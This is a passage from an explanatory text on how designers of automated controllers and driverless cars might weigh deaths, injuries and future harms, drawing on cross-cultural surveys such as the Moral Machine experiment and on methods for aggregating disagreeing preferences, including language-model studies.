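A designer could set the cut-off by predictability, so that the controller ignores unforeseeable effects but still counts foreseeable harm to the plant's neighbours. The controller would count an effect only if there is evidence that one action makes it more likely than another. This is better than a fixed number of years, because some distant effects are easier to predict than near ones. A toxicologist may be able to estimate the cancers a chemical will cause in 20 years, while nobody can say which cars will pass the plant in ten minutes. But a company could keep harms out of the calculation by not studying them. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a cautious estimate for any chemical the company has not tested.

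The controller could instead count only the harms for which the operator is responsible. This would include illness from the plant's own chemicals but exclude a crash caused by a neighbour speeding to see the fire. It fits how people assign blame, but it would also exclude the riders who stop wearing helmets, because that is their own choice. If the test were legal responsibility, the result would depend on time limits. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive generally ends a manufacturer's liability after 10 years, but allows 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The plant's controller would ignore harm to the neighbours and wait for the worker under a 10-year limit, but would count that harm and close the doors under a 25-year limit.

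It is usually better to leave the long-run effects to the designer. Goodall notes that programmers write a car's crash logic months or years before it is needed, so they have time to consult toxicologists and study how people respond. The controller can then predict a few seconds or minutes ahead and add a value for the situation it expects to leave behind:

$$C(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} h_t + V(s_T)\right]$$

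Here $h_t$ is the harm at time $t$, $s_T$ is the situation at the end of the planning horizon, and $V(s_T)$ is the designer's estimate of the harm still to come. A chess program similarly evaluates the position it has reached when it cannot search to the end of the game. In the plant example, if 200 neighbours have breathed the chemical by the end of the horizon, $V(s_T)$ would be 2 deaths. This lets the controller count their illness without predicting the next 20 years.

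Effects on people's behaviour need different treatment, because they depend on what all the machines do and on what the public knows about them. The designer can handle these effects with general rules, such as ignoring whether someone is wearing a helmet.

The designer then has to keep the estimates up to date. If new research cut the neighbours' risk from 1% to 0.4%, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.88 without discounting, and the controller should wait for the worker. But the controller would keep shutting the doors until somebody updated the risk estimate.

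## Whether cultures agree on the trade-offs

A manufacturer might sell the same plant controller in fifty countries. The designer's weights for deaths, injuries and later illness would affect whether the controller closed the fire doors on the worker, and people in some of those countries might have chosen different weights.

Countries can disagree in direction or only in strength. If people in one country would rather save the young and people in another would rather save the old, no single rule suits both. Differences in strength can also reverse a decision. Suppose people in two countries agree that death is worse than a serious injury, but people in the first think the injury is a tenth as bad as a death and people in the second think it is a fifth as bad. In the plant, the thirty injuries change the decision once the weight of an injury exceeds about 0.133, so a controller with the first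 country's weight waits for the worker and one with the second country's weight shuts the doors on him.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of answers comes from a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable accident. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than 2.3 million people took part, according to the paper's accepted manuscript.

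Each dilemma showed two outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and higher or lower social status. The program also randomly varied which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

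Because these details varied at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one separately. For age, the measure is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

averaged over everything else that varied. It is 0 if age made no difference and 1 if visitors always spared the young. The worldwide figure was 0.49. One of the two groups always survives, so visitors spared the younger group in about 75% of the age dilemmas and the older group in the other 25%.

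The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more characters over fewer. Visitors also tended to spare women, fit people, people of higher status and pedestrians crossing legally. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving, and the manuscript describes both preferences as too weak to matter much for policy.

A designer can't put these numbers straight into a utility function. $\Delta P$ measures how consistently people chose one side, not how many people on the other side they would give up for it. Suppose everybody thought a child's life was worth 1% more than an adult's. With nothing else at stake, they would all save the child, and $\Delta P$ would be 1, although the correct weight would be only 1.01. Maureen Cropper and colleagues did ask Americans for an exchange rate in a 1994 survey. The median respondent considered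 saving one 20-year-old equivalent to saving seven 60-year-olds, a far larger difference than counting years of life would give.

### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by similarity of preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The same clusters appeared among visitors who used the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so differences in translation probably don't explain them.

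Visitors from the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than other visitors did, and visitors from the Southern cluster had a much stronger one. The Southern cluster also favored humans over pets less strongly, and women and fit people more strongly. All three clusters gave about the same priority to pedestrians over passengers and to people obeying the law.

Most of these differences are in how strong the preference is. In Awad and colleagues' charts, national scores for sparing the larger group run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so even the lowest-scoring countries clearly preferred to save more people. Scores for sparing women run from roughly 0 to 0.3. Nearly every country favoured women, though a few may have been neutral or favoured men.

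The experiment's website makes the differences between countries look larger because it rescales each preference from 0, for the country where it is weakest, to 1, for the country where it is strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the rescaled scores for four countries.

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
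| More characters over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Younger over older | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of zero means that Japanese visitors had the weakest preference for the larger group among 117 countries, but they still had one. If the unscaled scores ran from exactly 0.4 to 0.6, Japanese visitors would have spared the larger group in 70% of dilemmas and Americans in 77%. A designer who read the zero as indifference would build a car for Japan that ignored the number of people in its path.

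In individualistic countries, visitors cared more about saving the larger group and the young. In countries with more economic inequality, they treated people of high and low status more unequally. The preference for saving women was stronger where women's health and survival were better. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because they see people break such rules more often. That could matter for planners that give less weight to careless pedestrians, since a rule that seems fair in Munich may seem harsh in a city where everybody has to cross against the lights.

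These patterns are loose. The seven correlations that Awad and colleagues report range from 0.29 to 0.50, so even the strongest leaves about three-quarters of the variation in countries' rankings unexplained. A designer couldn't work out a country's preferences from its wealth or individualism.

### Killing one person to save five

The same website offered three older dilemmas about whether a bystander should sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In Switch, the bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker. In Loop, the side track leads back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the worker. In Footbridge, the bystander pushes a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

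For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 people, at least 200 in each country. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The percentages fell in this order in all 42 countries.

We can express the answers as the weight $w$ that a controller gives to a death it causes, relative to a death it fails to prevent. Someone who diverts the trolley has a $w$ below 5, at least in that situation. Someone who refuses has a $w$ above 5, or rejects such counting altogether. The drop from 81% to 51% means that for about three people in ten, $w$ depends on how the victim dies. Closing the fire doors resembles Switch more than Footbridge, because the doors contain the fire whether or not anyone is behind them.

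Approval varied between countries much more than the order did. Americans approved of the sacrifice far more often than people in China or Japan, as earlier studies had found. But Awad and colleagues point out that the United States was among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones. Comparing only those countries therefore exaggerates the gap between East and West. Asian countries also differ a lot from each other.

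One explanation is that approving of the sacrifice is riskier where friends are hard to replace, because other studies have found that people who approve seem less trustworthy. Researchers say a society has high relational mobility if people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, and low relational mobility if they depend on the same few relationships for life. Consistent with this explanation, relational mobility correlated with approval across 23 countries, at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. Among the Asian countries alone the correlations were as high as 0.95, but the reported statistics imply that there were only six such countries.

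If this explanation is right, some people may reject the sacrifice because of how approval would look. A machine doesn't risk losing friends, so its designer would want to know what people in those countries think it should do, rather than what they would admit to doing themselves. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, found a similar gap. They asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act and how many people out of 100 would find the action acceptable. Both groups rated their own willingness to act lower than the acceptance they expected from others. The gap was larger among the Chinese participants, who were also less willing to pull the switch. The final English sample had only 94 people, most of them with degrees.

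### A replication in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested why people object to pushing the man. They asked 27,502 people in 45 countries to rate such sacrifices from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). In some versions the rescuer had to use physical force on the victim, and in some the victim's death was the means of saving the others.

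People in all three clusters found the sacrifice less acceptable when it required physical effort, which lowered the average rating in the trolley dilemmas by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. They also objected more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others. Earlier American research had found that the two factors reinforce each other, and Bago and colleagues confirmed this in the Western cluster. The evidence from the Eastern and Southern clusters was inconclusive.

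This was partly because the samples were small. Bago and colleagues excluded 81% of the participants from their main analysis, most often because they already knew the trolley problem. To test how the factors combine, they had wanted 1,800 people in each cluster, but they ended up with 323 in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern. People in the Eastern cluster were also more likely to find the dilemmas confusing (19%, compared with 9% in the Western cluster). When they included everyone, they did find strong evidence in the Eastern cluster for the trolley dilemmas, but still none for a second set about a speedboat.

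They found no good evidence that people in collectivist countries judge such sacrifices differently, but in the Moral Machine data, people in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for sparing the larger group. The two results may be compatible, because choosing to spare the larger group when a car must hit somebody is different from approving an attack on a bystander. Still, a designer would have little evidence for giving deaths the system causes a different weight in collectivist countries.

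The objection to physical effort is the most universal finding in these studies but the least useful for a machine, because a controller that closes a door uses no muscles, and the objection has no obvious counterpart in its utility function. The objection to using somebody's death as a means does have a counterpart, which would rule out taking a healthy patient's organs or steering a truck into a bystander to slow the truck.

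### Who answered

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and they were not typical of their countries. In the trolley study, Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. In defense of the data, they say that nobody has ever put such questions to representative samples in dozens of countries, and that the Moral Machine results match other surveys' findings on cultural differences. Adjusting the data to fit each country's population gave similar results.

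The match with other surveys is good evidence that the differences between countries are real, but weaker evidence of how strong each preference is. If young people are overrepresented everywhere and tend to favour the young, every country's score for age could be too high even if the ranking of countries is right. The scores of countries with few players are also imprecise. Somebody who played one session saw two dilemmas about age, so a country with 101 such players provided 202 answers. The margin of error on its score for age would be about 0.12 either way, more than half the distance between the highest and lowest countries in the charts.

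Studies suggest that we know even less about how people who rarely use the internet judge these trade-offs. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, reports that people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less willing than Canadians to accept a sacrifice for the greater good. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of such sacrifices among a farming population in Nicaragua. Because these two small societies differ, we can't predict what a third would think.

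### Disagreement inside a country

Nearly half a million Moral Machine visitors gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religious views. None of these changed any preference by as much as 0.1 on the $\Delta P$ scale, and no group reversed a preference. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, compared 14 groups in these data and also found no reversals among people, but language models told to answer as members of the same groups did reverse some preferences.

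People in the same country also disagree. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* that values in general vary within a country by age and social position. Even people with the same background often choose differently. Suppose 90% of people in one country would divert the trolley and 70% in another. Two people picked at random, one from each country, would disagree 34% of the time, compared with 32% for two people from a single country where 80% would divert it. Giving every country its own utility function would therefore remove very little of the disagreement.

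### The option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that leaving out this option made people appear to prefer inequality. They surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to choose which group a car should save, and the other half could also answer that it should treat both groups equally. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

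That option might have been popular partly because its wording did not mention killing. In a second survey, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who were obeying the law. In a third survey, of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers who they are.

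In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answer that the wording still matters. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds better than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", although both describe the same car. The more neutral wording in the second survey had already reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They add that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when they answered, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared.

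The preference for saving the young would have disappeared only if nearly everyone had ignored age. If 51% of visitors ignored age and the other 49% always saved the young, $\Delta P$ would be 0.49, exactly as observed. But the Moral Machine result is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's first survey, in which about 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. If 80% of the website's visitors had ignored age, $\Delta P$ could not have been above 0.20. Unless the visitors had very different views from the people in the survey, many people who support equality in principle must save the child when they see the two groups.

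Awad and colleagues also have answers from 585,531 visitors who could set a slider for each preference, with equal treatment in the middle. Most kept a clear preference for humans, larger groups, the young and people obeying the law. The middle was the most common setting for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course. The two methods gave different results for social status, as visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider. Each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices, which probably drew the answers towards the dilemma results. Counting only the sliders that visitors had moved gave similar results, though visitors may not have moved them far enough to match their views.

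Saving more people is the only preference that appears with every method. In Bigman and Gray's first survey, equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the eight questions, and the exception was whether to save more people. Whether age should count is still disputed, and a controller has no good reason to consider gender, fitness or status. But Bigman and Gray surveyed people in only two Western countries, and the published slider results combine visitors from around the world, so we don't know whether people in Indonesia or Mexico would choose equality as often.

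### How bad injuries are

Everyone hit in the Moral Machine's scenarios died, so its results don't cover injuries. The best international evidence on injuries comes from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates how much health people lose to each illness and injury. For a study published in 2012, Joshua Salomon and colleagues surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. They described two people with different health problems and asked which of them was healthier. They used the answers to estimate disability weights for 220 conditions, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

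The surveys agreed closely. Each country's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. In 2015 Salomon and colleagues added about 30,000 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. A smaller study by Bedirhan Üstün and colleagues in 1999 had found less agreement. Its 241 informants in 14 countries ranked 17 conditions in a broadly similar order, but the countries differed significantly on 13 of them.

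The health economist Erik Nord argued in 2013 that Salomon and colleagues had overstated the agreement, and that it was unclear what people meant when they called somebody "healthier". Respondents might have been judging how ill a person was rather than how bad the person's life was. Correlations can also be high even when people disagree about close comparisons, if the list includes many easy ones, such as whether a broken neck is worse than a sprained ankle.

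Correlation also ignores scale, which is a more serious problem for a controller. If every weight in one country were exactly twice the weight in another, the correlation would be 1, but the two sets of weights could still lead to opposite decisions in the plant. The household surveys could not detect such a difference, because they asked people to compare health problems only with each other. Only the internet volunteers answered the questions about programmes that prevented deaths or illnesses, which Salomon and colleagues used to place the conditions on a scale that included death. Households in Peru and Tanzania therefore agreed on the order of injuries and the relative distances between them, but this does not show that they would accept the same number of injuries to prevent a death.

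The wording of an injury's description can affect its weight more than the respondents' country does. The 2012 study gave a weight of 0.047 to a treated spinal injury that paralyses the legs. After Salomon and colleagues revised the description, the weight rose to 0.296. Suppose the plant explosion would permanently paralyse the thirty people it injures, and everyone has the same number of years left. The controller would then wait for the worker at the first weight and close the doors at the second.

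In half of Jiang and Harvey's dilemmas, the train would kill whoever it hit, and in the other half it would injure them severely but without lasting effects. Whether people would be killed or injured made no difference to how willing participants were to sacrifice one person for five. An ordinary utility function predicts the same result, because changing all the deaths to injuries multiplies every utility by the same number and doesn't change how the options rank. To learn how people weigh injuries against deaths, a study would need to put one death on one track and several injuries on the other.

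### Patience

Countries differ considerably in how strongly people prefer to receive money sooner. In 2018 Armin Falk and colleagues published a survey of 80,000 people, with representative samples from 76 countries. Respondents chose between a payment today and a larger one in a year. People in Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States were among the most patient. But differences between countries accounted for less than a fifth of the variation, and the rest was between people in the same country.

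Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) tested 13,629 people in 61 countries. In every country, they found the same departures from a constant discount rate, such as being more impatient about gains than about losses. People in countries with more inequality and worse financial conditions tended to choose earlier payments. Somebody who needs food this week, or who doubts that a promised payment will arrive, has a good reason to take the money now, so these choices may have little to do with how much people care about the future.

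None of those reasons applies to a stranger's death, so a designer shouldn't use patience about money to discount future deaths. Surveys about saving lives are much rarer. In the 1994 American survey, the median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years. Someone with that view would wait for the worker in the plant, because the neighbours' later deaths from the chemical would count for little. Christine Poulos and Dale Whittington (2000) asked similar questions in Bulgaria, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mozambique, Uganda and Ukraine, and found that people there also preferred to save lives sooner.

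These answers seem to agree across very different countries, and they conflict with the argument that a death is equally bad whenever it happens. But Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that they depend heavily on how the question is asked. When he asked Americans in other ways, many gave future lives about the same value as present ones. Some people who choose the earlier programme may expect doctors to find another way to save the later victims. Parfit and Cowen argued that such a belief should change the estimated probability that those victims die, not the value of their lives.

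### Probabilities instead of certain deaths

Real controllers hardly ever choose between two certain deaths. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their dilemmas unrealistically assumed certainty about who the characters were and what would happen to them. *Morality on the road* points out that most driving decisions have low stakes but always carry some risk of a severe outcome. It also cites evidence that people weigh a driver's character, conduct and results differently when less is at stake. Answers to dilemmas about certain death may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary driving.

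Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of Germans how a driverless car should position itself in everyday traffic, where each position shifts some risk from one road user to another. Respondents were willing to accept more risk themselves to protect others, and they did not simply minimise the chance of a collision. Their answers were more generous than those Bonnefon and colleagues got when they asked Americans about buying a car that would kill them to save pedestrians. The difference might come from the question or from the country, and finding out which would require a study that asked both questions in both countries.

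### Whether survey answers should guide a designer

Even a perfect survey would only show what people prefer. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) argues that nobody can derive what a machine ought to do from such facts alone. It gives the example of a culture that values members of a minority race less, where a car that followed local preferences would act on that prejudice. Designers could leave race out of the survey, as the Moral Machine did, but they would then be relying on an ethical principle of their own, and would have to explain why it does not also exclude age or status.

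Awad and colleagues say policymakers could reasonably reject the majority's preference for sparing children, as Germany's ethics commission did by ruling out distinctions based on age, but should prepare for public anger when a car kills a child. They also argue that people will refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. This is a good reason to run surveys, but it shows only that public opinion limits which rules will work, not that the rules the public prefers are right.

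Surveys matter more when the right decision depends on what the people at risk would accept. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker themselves hold that ethical principles set the conditions an action must meet and that observation shows whether it meets them. If the principle is that a plant may endanger its neighbours only with their agreement, somebody has to ask them whether they agree. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" method, favoured by some scholars, that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. This method could remove obvious prejudices, though experts from a single country may mistake their own customs for principles.

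### What is shared and what is unknown

| Part of the utility function | Agreement across countries |
|---|---|
| Saving more people rather than fewer | Broad agreement in direction, differences in strength |
| Extra weight on deaths the controller causes | Same order of dilemmas in 42 countries, different levels of approval |
| Priority for the young | Same direction in forced choices, but unclear when people can choose equality |
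| Gender, fitness and social status | Strength varies, and most people reject these factors when they can |
| Which injuries are worse | Broad agreement, with disputes about the method |
| How many injuries equal a death | Almost untested |
| Weight on deaths in the distant future | A few surveys, with answers that depend on the wording |
| Extra weight on disasters, and the sharing of risk | Untested across countries |

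Willingness to pay for safety also differs between countries, mainly because incomes do.

The broad agreement is mostly about the direction of the trade-offs, but the decision in the plant depends on the exact values of the exponent on deaths, the injury weight and the discount rate. None of these surveys shows whether most people in any country would choose values that would lead to closing the doors.

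## Setting one function for people who disagree

Better surveys would give designers more exact numbers, but they would probably also reveal disagreement about them. Suppose 60% of people consider a serious injury 0.1 times as bad as a death, and the other 40% consider it 0.266 times as bad. The plant's controller has to either wait for the worker, as the 60% would want, or close the fire doors on him, as the 40% would want.

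### Averaging and voting

| Way of combining the two groups | Injury weight | Choice in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Average everybody's weight | 0.166 | Close the doors |
| Take the median weight | 0.1 | Wait |
| Hold a majority vote on the action | None | Wait |
| Follow one person picked at random | 0.1 or 0.266 | Wait with probability 0.6 |

With the average weight, the doors close against the majority's wishes, because the minority's weight is much further from the tipping point of 0.133 than the majority's. In a vote, that distance would not matter, only which side of the tipping point each person's weight is on.

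Nobody can hold an election during a fire. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, therefore proposed a vote among models of the voters. They used about 18.3 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people, or 14 each on average. Their program describes each outcome by a list of features $x$, such as the number of victims and their ages, and learns a list of weights $\beta$ for each voter. It assumes that the voter's utility for an outcome is $\beta \cdot x$ plus some random noise, so the chance that the voter prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is

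$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\bigl(\beta \cdot (x - y)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If the two outcomes have equal scores, the chance is 50%. If $x$ scores one point higher, it is 84%.

The program then averages the voters' weights into a single model. When a machine faces a dilemma, it calculates the votes this model implies and applies a voting rule to them. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters, because any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will accept the option with the highest average score.

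That theorem applies to the averaged model, which treats all disagreement as random scatter around one shared view. It doesn't cover a population split into two camps, like the one in the table, where a real vote and the average give opposite answers. Averaging also gives consistent voters more influence unless the program rescales the weights. Because the noise has the same size for everyone, someone who always saves the larger group gets a larger weight on the number of people saved than someone who wavers.

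Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to minorities. They imagine a majority and a minority whose members agree among themselves, and represent each group's weights by an arrow of the same length. The angle $\theta$ between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, the average arrow lies at an angle $\varphi$ from the majority's, where

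$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha \sin\theta}{1 - \alpha + \alpha\cos\theta}$$

and the minority gets its way in a fraction $\varphi/\theta$ of disputes. A minority of 30% wins 29.6% of disputes when the angle is 30 degrees, 25.8% at 90 degrees and only 12.5% at 150 degrees. Averaging therefore serves a minority worst when it disagrees most. The minority in the plant wins because this is a single dispute in which its view is further from the tipping point, whereas Feffer and colleagues count disputes of every kind.

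People can also misreport their views. If the 60% claimed that an injury was worth 0.04 deaths instead of 0.1, the average would fall to 0.130 and the controller would wait. The 40% could then exaggerate in the other direction. Feffer and colleagues proved that the two groups may never reach a stable pair of answers, and that if they do, the majority wins every dispute.

The median gives people no reason to exaggerate, because someone already above it cannot raise it by naming a higher value. But it also gives a united minority of 40% no influence. Following the view of a randomly chosen person rewards honesty and gives each group influence in exact proportion to its size, but it lets a random draw decide whether the worker lives.

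Another idea is to share out decisions over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules of this kind on Moral Machine data, with models of whole countries as the voters, but cautions that the results do not show such models are fit for real use. In a company with many plants, proportional sharing could mean waiting in 60% of fires and closing the doors in 40%. Taking turns is fair when the people who lose today can win tomorrow, but a worker who dies because it was the other group's turn cannot benefit from later decisions.

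The median seems the best of these methods for setting a single number, such as the injury weight. It is harder to use for several numbers at once, because combining the median injury weight with the median discount rate may produce a function that nobody holds.

### Preferences as a justification

All these methods assume that people's preferences are a good guide to what a machine ought to do. Kim and colleagues argue that nobody can derive a machine's duties from survey results alone, and they apply this objection to the voting system. Utility in utilitarian ethics means something valuable in itself, such as happiness, but in a voting model it represents only what people would choose, and they may choose out of prejudice. Kim and colleagues also reject the principle that machines should reflect human preferences, which a designer might use to justify relying on votes, because most people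 cheat a little and some societies have condoned slavery.

Noothigattu and colleagues claim less for their system. They would use it only when the machine has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it, and they see society's view as an approximation for cases where ethicists disagree. They also cite an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's judgements can cancel out individual moral mistakes. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but if nearly everybody undervalues the lives of disabled people, averaging will not correct the mistake.

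The objection is much weaker when no principle supplies an answer. A designer can conclude from ethical theory that race should be ignored, but can't work out from it whether a broken pelvis is 0.1 or 0.2 times as bad as a death. The people who might suffer the injury seem best placed to judge that. Rachel Freedman and colleagues gave preferences a similarly limited role in a kidney exchange, which matches patients with donors. They asked 289 people to compare types of patient, then used the answers only to break ties between plans that would give the same number of patients a kidney.

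### Learning from ratings

Instead of asking people about their principles, a designer can show them what a machine did and ask which action was better. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this with 200 invented emergencies in which a car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. A rule book gave the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. Two people from a college, neither of whom had studied ethics, compared pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethical. A program learned a score $R$ for each manoeuvre from their answers, on the assumption that

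$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The car then learned by trial and error to earn a high reward. This score made up 70% of the reward, and basic safety made up the rest.

In the 40 test emergencies, the car minimised casualties only 42.5% of the time. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human ratings and trained it on the programmed reward alone, the figure peaked at 90.3%. They think the car had learned the preferences of its raters, who admired self-sacrifice and preferred doing nothing to steering harm towards somebody, even when steering would have reduced the number of victims.

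This explanation is only partly convincing. The car never swerved left, although swerving left was the right answer in half of the 200 emergencies, so a car that always swerved left would have done better. A dislike of redirecting harm should discourage swerving right just as much, but the car often swerved right. One of the paper's own captions attributes the score to fitting noise in the ratings. With only two raters, nobody can distinguish a common moral view from two people's quirks. The comparison is also between a test score and the best score during training.

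Even a perfect version of the experiment would not show that ratings make a car less ethical. The 90.3% result shows that a program can learn a rule somebody has already written, so a designer who wants to minimise casualties should program that rule directly. Ratings are useful for finding out what people value, but the designer has to check what the machine has learned from them before using it.

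### Language models on crash dilemmas

A designer might consider using a language model's answers directly, because the model has been trained on an enormous number of human judgements. In 2025 Zhijing Jin and colleagues published MultiTP, which puts Moral Machine dilemmas to language models in 107 languages and compares the answers with each country's preferences. Dao-Sy and colleagues report that most of the 19 models agreed only weakly with those preferences.

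Larger models come closer to the human average. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model versions with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He measured the strength of nine preferences in each, such as favouring the young or the larger group, and calculated how far these nine numbers were from the worldwide human ones. The distance fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human average, especially among the smaller ones.

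A model can move closer to the average human answer without becoming more ethical. Moral Machine respondents favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted cars to ignore those features. A model that matched the Moral Machine answers perfectly would be unusable in a German car, because German law forbids such distinctions.

Dao-Sy and colleagues' method from May 2026 adjusts a model to a country without retraining it. The model answers each dilemma as a young, a middle-aged and an older person from the country, and as a fourth persona representing the whole population, all with descriptions based on the World Values Survey. The method averages how strongly the four answers favour each option, then pulls the result towards the model's earlier decisions for the same country. Across 20 countries, this cut the distance from human preferences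 by 10 to 24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. For the model that ended up closest, the distance fell from 0.454 to 0.346, whereas describing the country's values in the prompt reduced it only to 0.452.

Little of the improvement depended on the country. On one model, the method reduced the distance by at least 0.06, and using a random or very different country's profile instead of the right one shrank that reduction by no more than 0.003. This may be partly because averaging makes the answers less extreme, which lowers the distance whichever country is involved. The largest model also still saved the larger group less often than people did in all 20 countries, although saving more people is the one preference that appeared in every kind of survey. Dao-Sy and colleagues warn that matching a majority's preference does not show that the preference ought to govern a decision.

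In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) started instead from a utility function and trained a model to follow it. They calculated the best moves in simple economic games for a selfish player and for one who also asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on each player's moves. Both copies approved of cars that save more people. The selfish copy was less willing to buy such a car when family members would be on board, while the other gave the same answer whoever was inside. This shows that an explicit function can shape a language model's choices. But if the designer has already written the function, an ordinary program can maximise it directly, and engineers can check that program much more easily than a language model.

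### A setting for each owner

People who cannot agree on one function could each choose their own. Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" for cars, which Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020) describe in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*. It has an altruistic setting, an impartial one and an egoistic one, or a continuous scale in between. On the continuous version, the owner sets a weight $k$ for the passengers' lives, and the car minimises

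$$k\,p_{\text{passenger}} + p_{\text{other}}$$

where the two probabilities are the chances of killing a passenger and somebody outside. Suppose staying on course has a 2% chance of killing the passenger, and swerving has a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian. The car stays on course at the impartial setting, where $k$ is 1, and swerves if $k$ is above 5. Contissa and colleagues want the law to limit $k$, since a very high value would endanger pedestrians to spare passengers a tiny risk.

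Millan Blanquel and colleagues suggest letting the car's owner choose from six ethical theories instead. The car first looks for a manoeuvre that hurts nobody. If there isn't one, it compares the remaining manoeuvres with the chosen theory and the legal requirements.

The best argument for a knob is that people may give their own lives some priority, as Parfit allowed David to do. But pedestrians may do the same, and they don't get a knob. A knob that could only lower the passengers' weight below 1 would avoid this problem, but a parent could then lower the weight on a child in the back seat. The argument doesn't work for the plant, because its owner is not the person behind the fire doors.

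Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for a mandatory common setting because free choice could leave everybody worse off. Suppose a selfish setting lowers an owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million but adds a total of 3 in a million to the risks of other owners. Each owner is safer choosing it, whatever the others do, but if all of them choose it, each owner's risk rises by a net 2 in a million. Pedestrians who own no car face more risk and get no benefit. A mandatory setting might put off some buyers, as the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest. That is a reason to choose the common setting carefully, but it doesn't justify letting each buyer decide how much a stranger's life counts.

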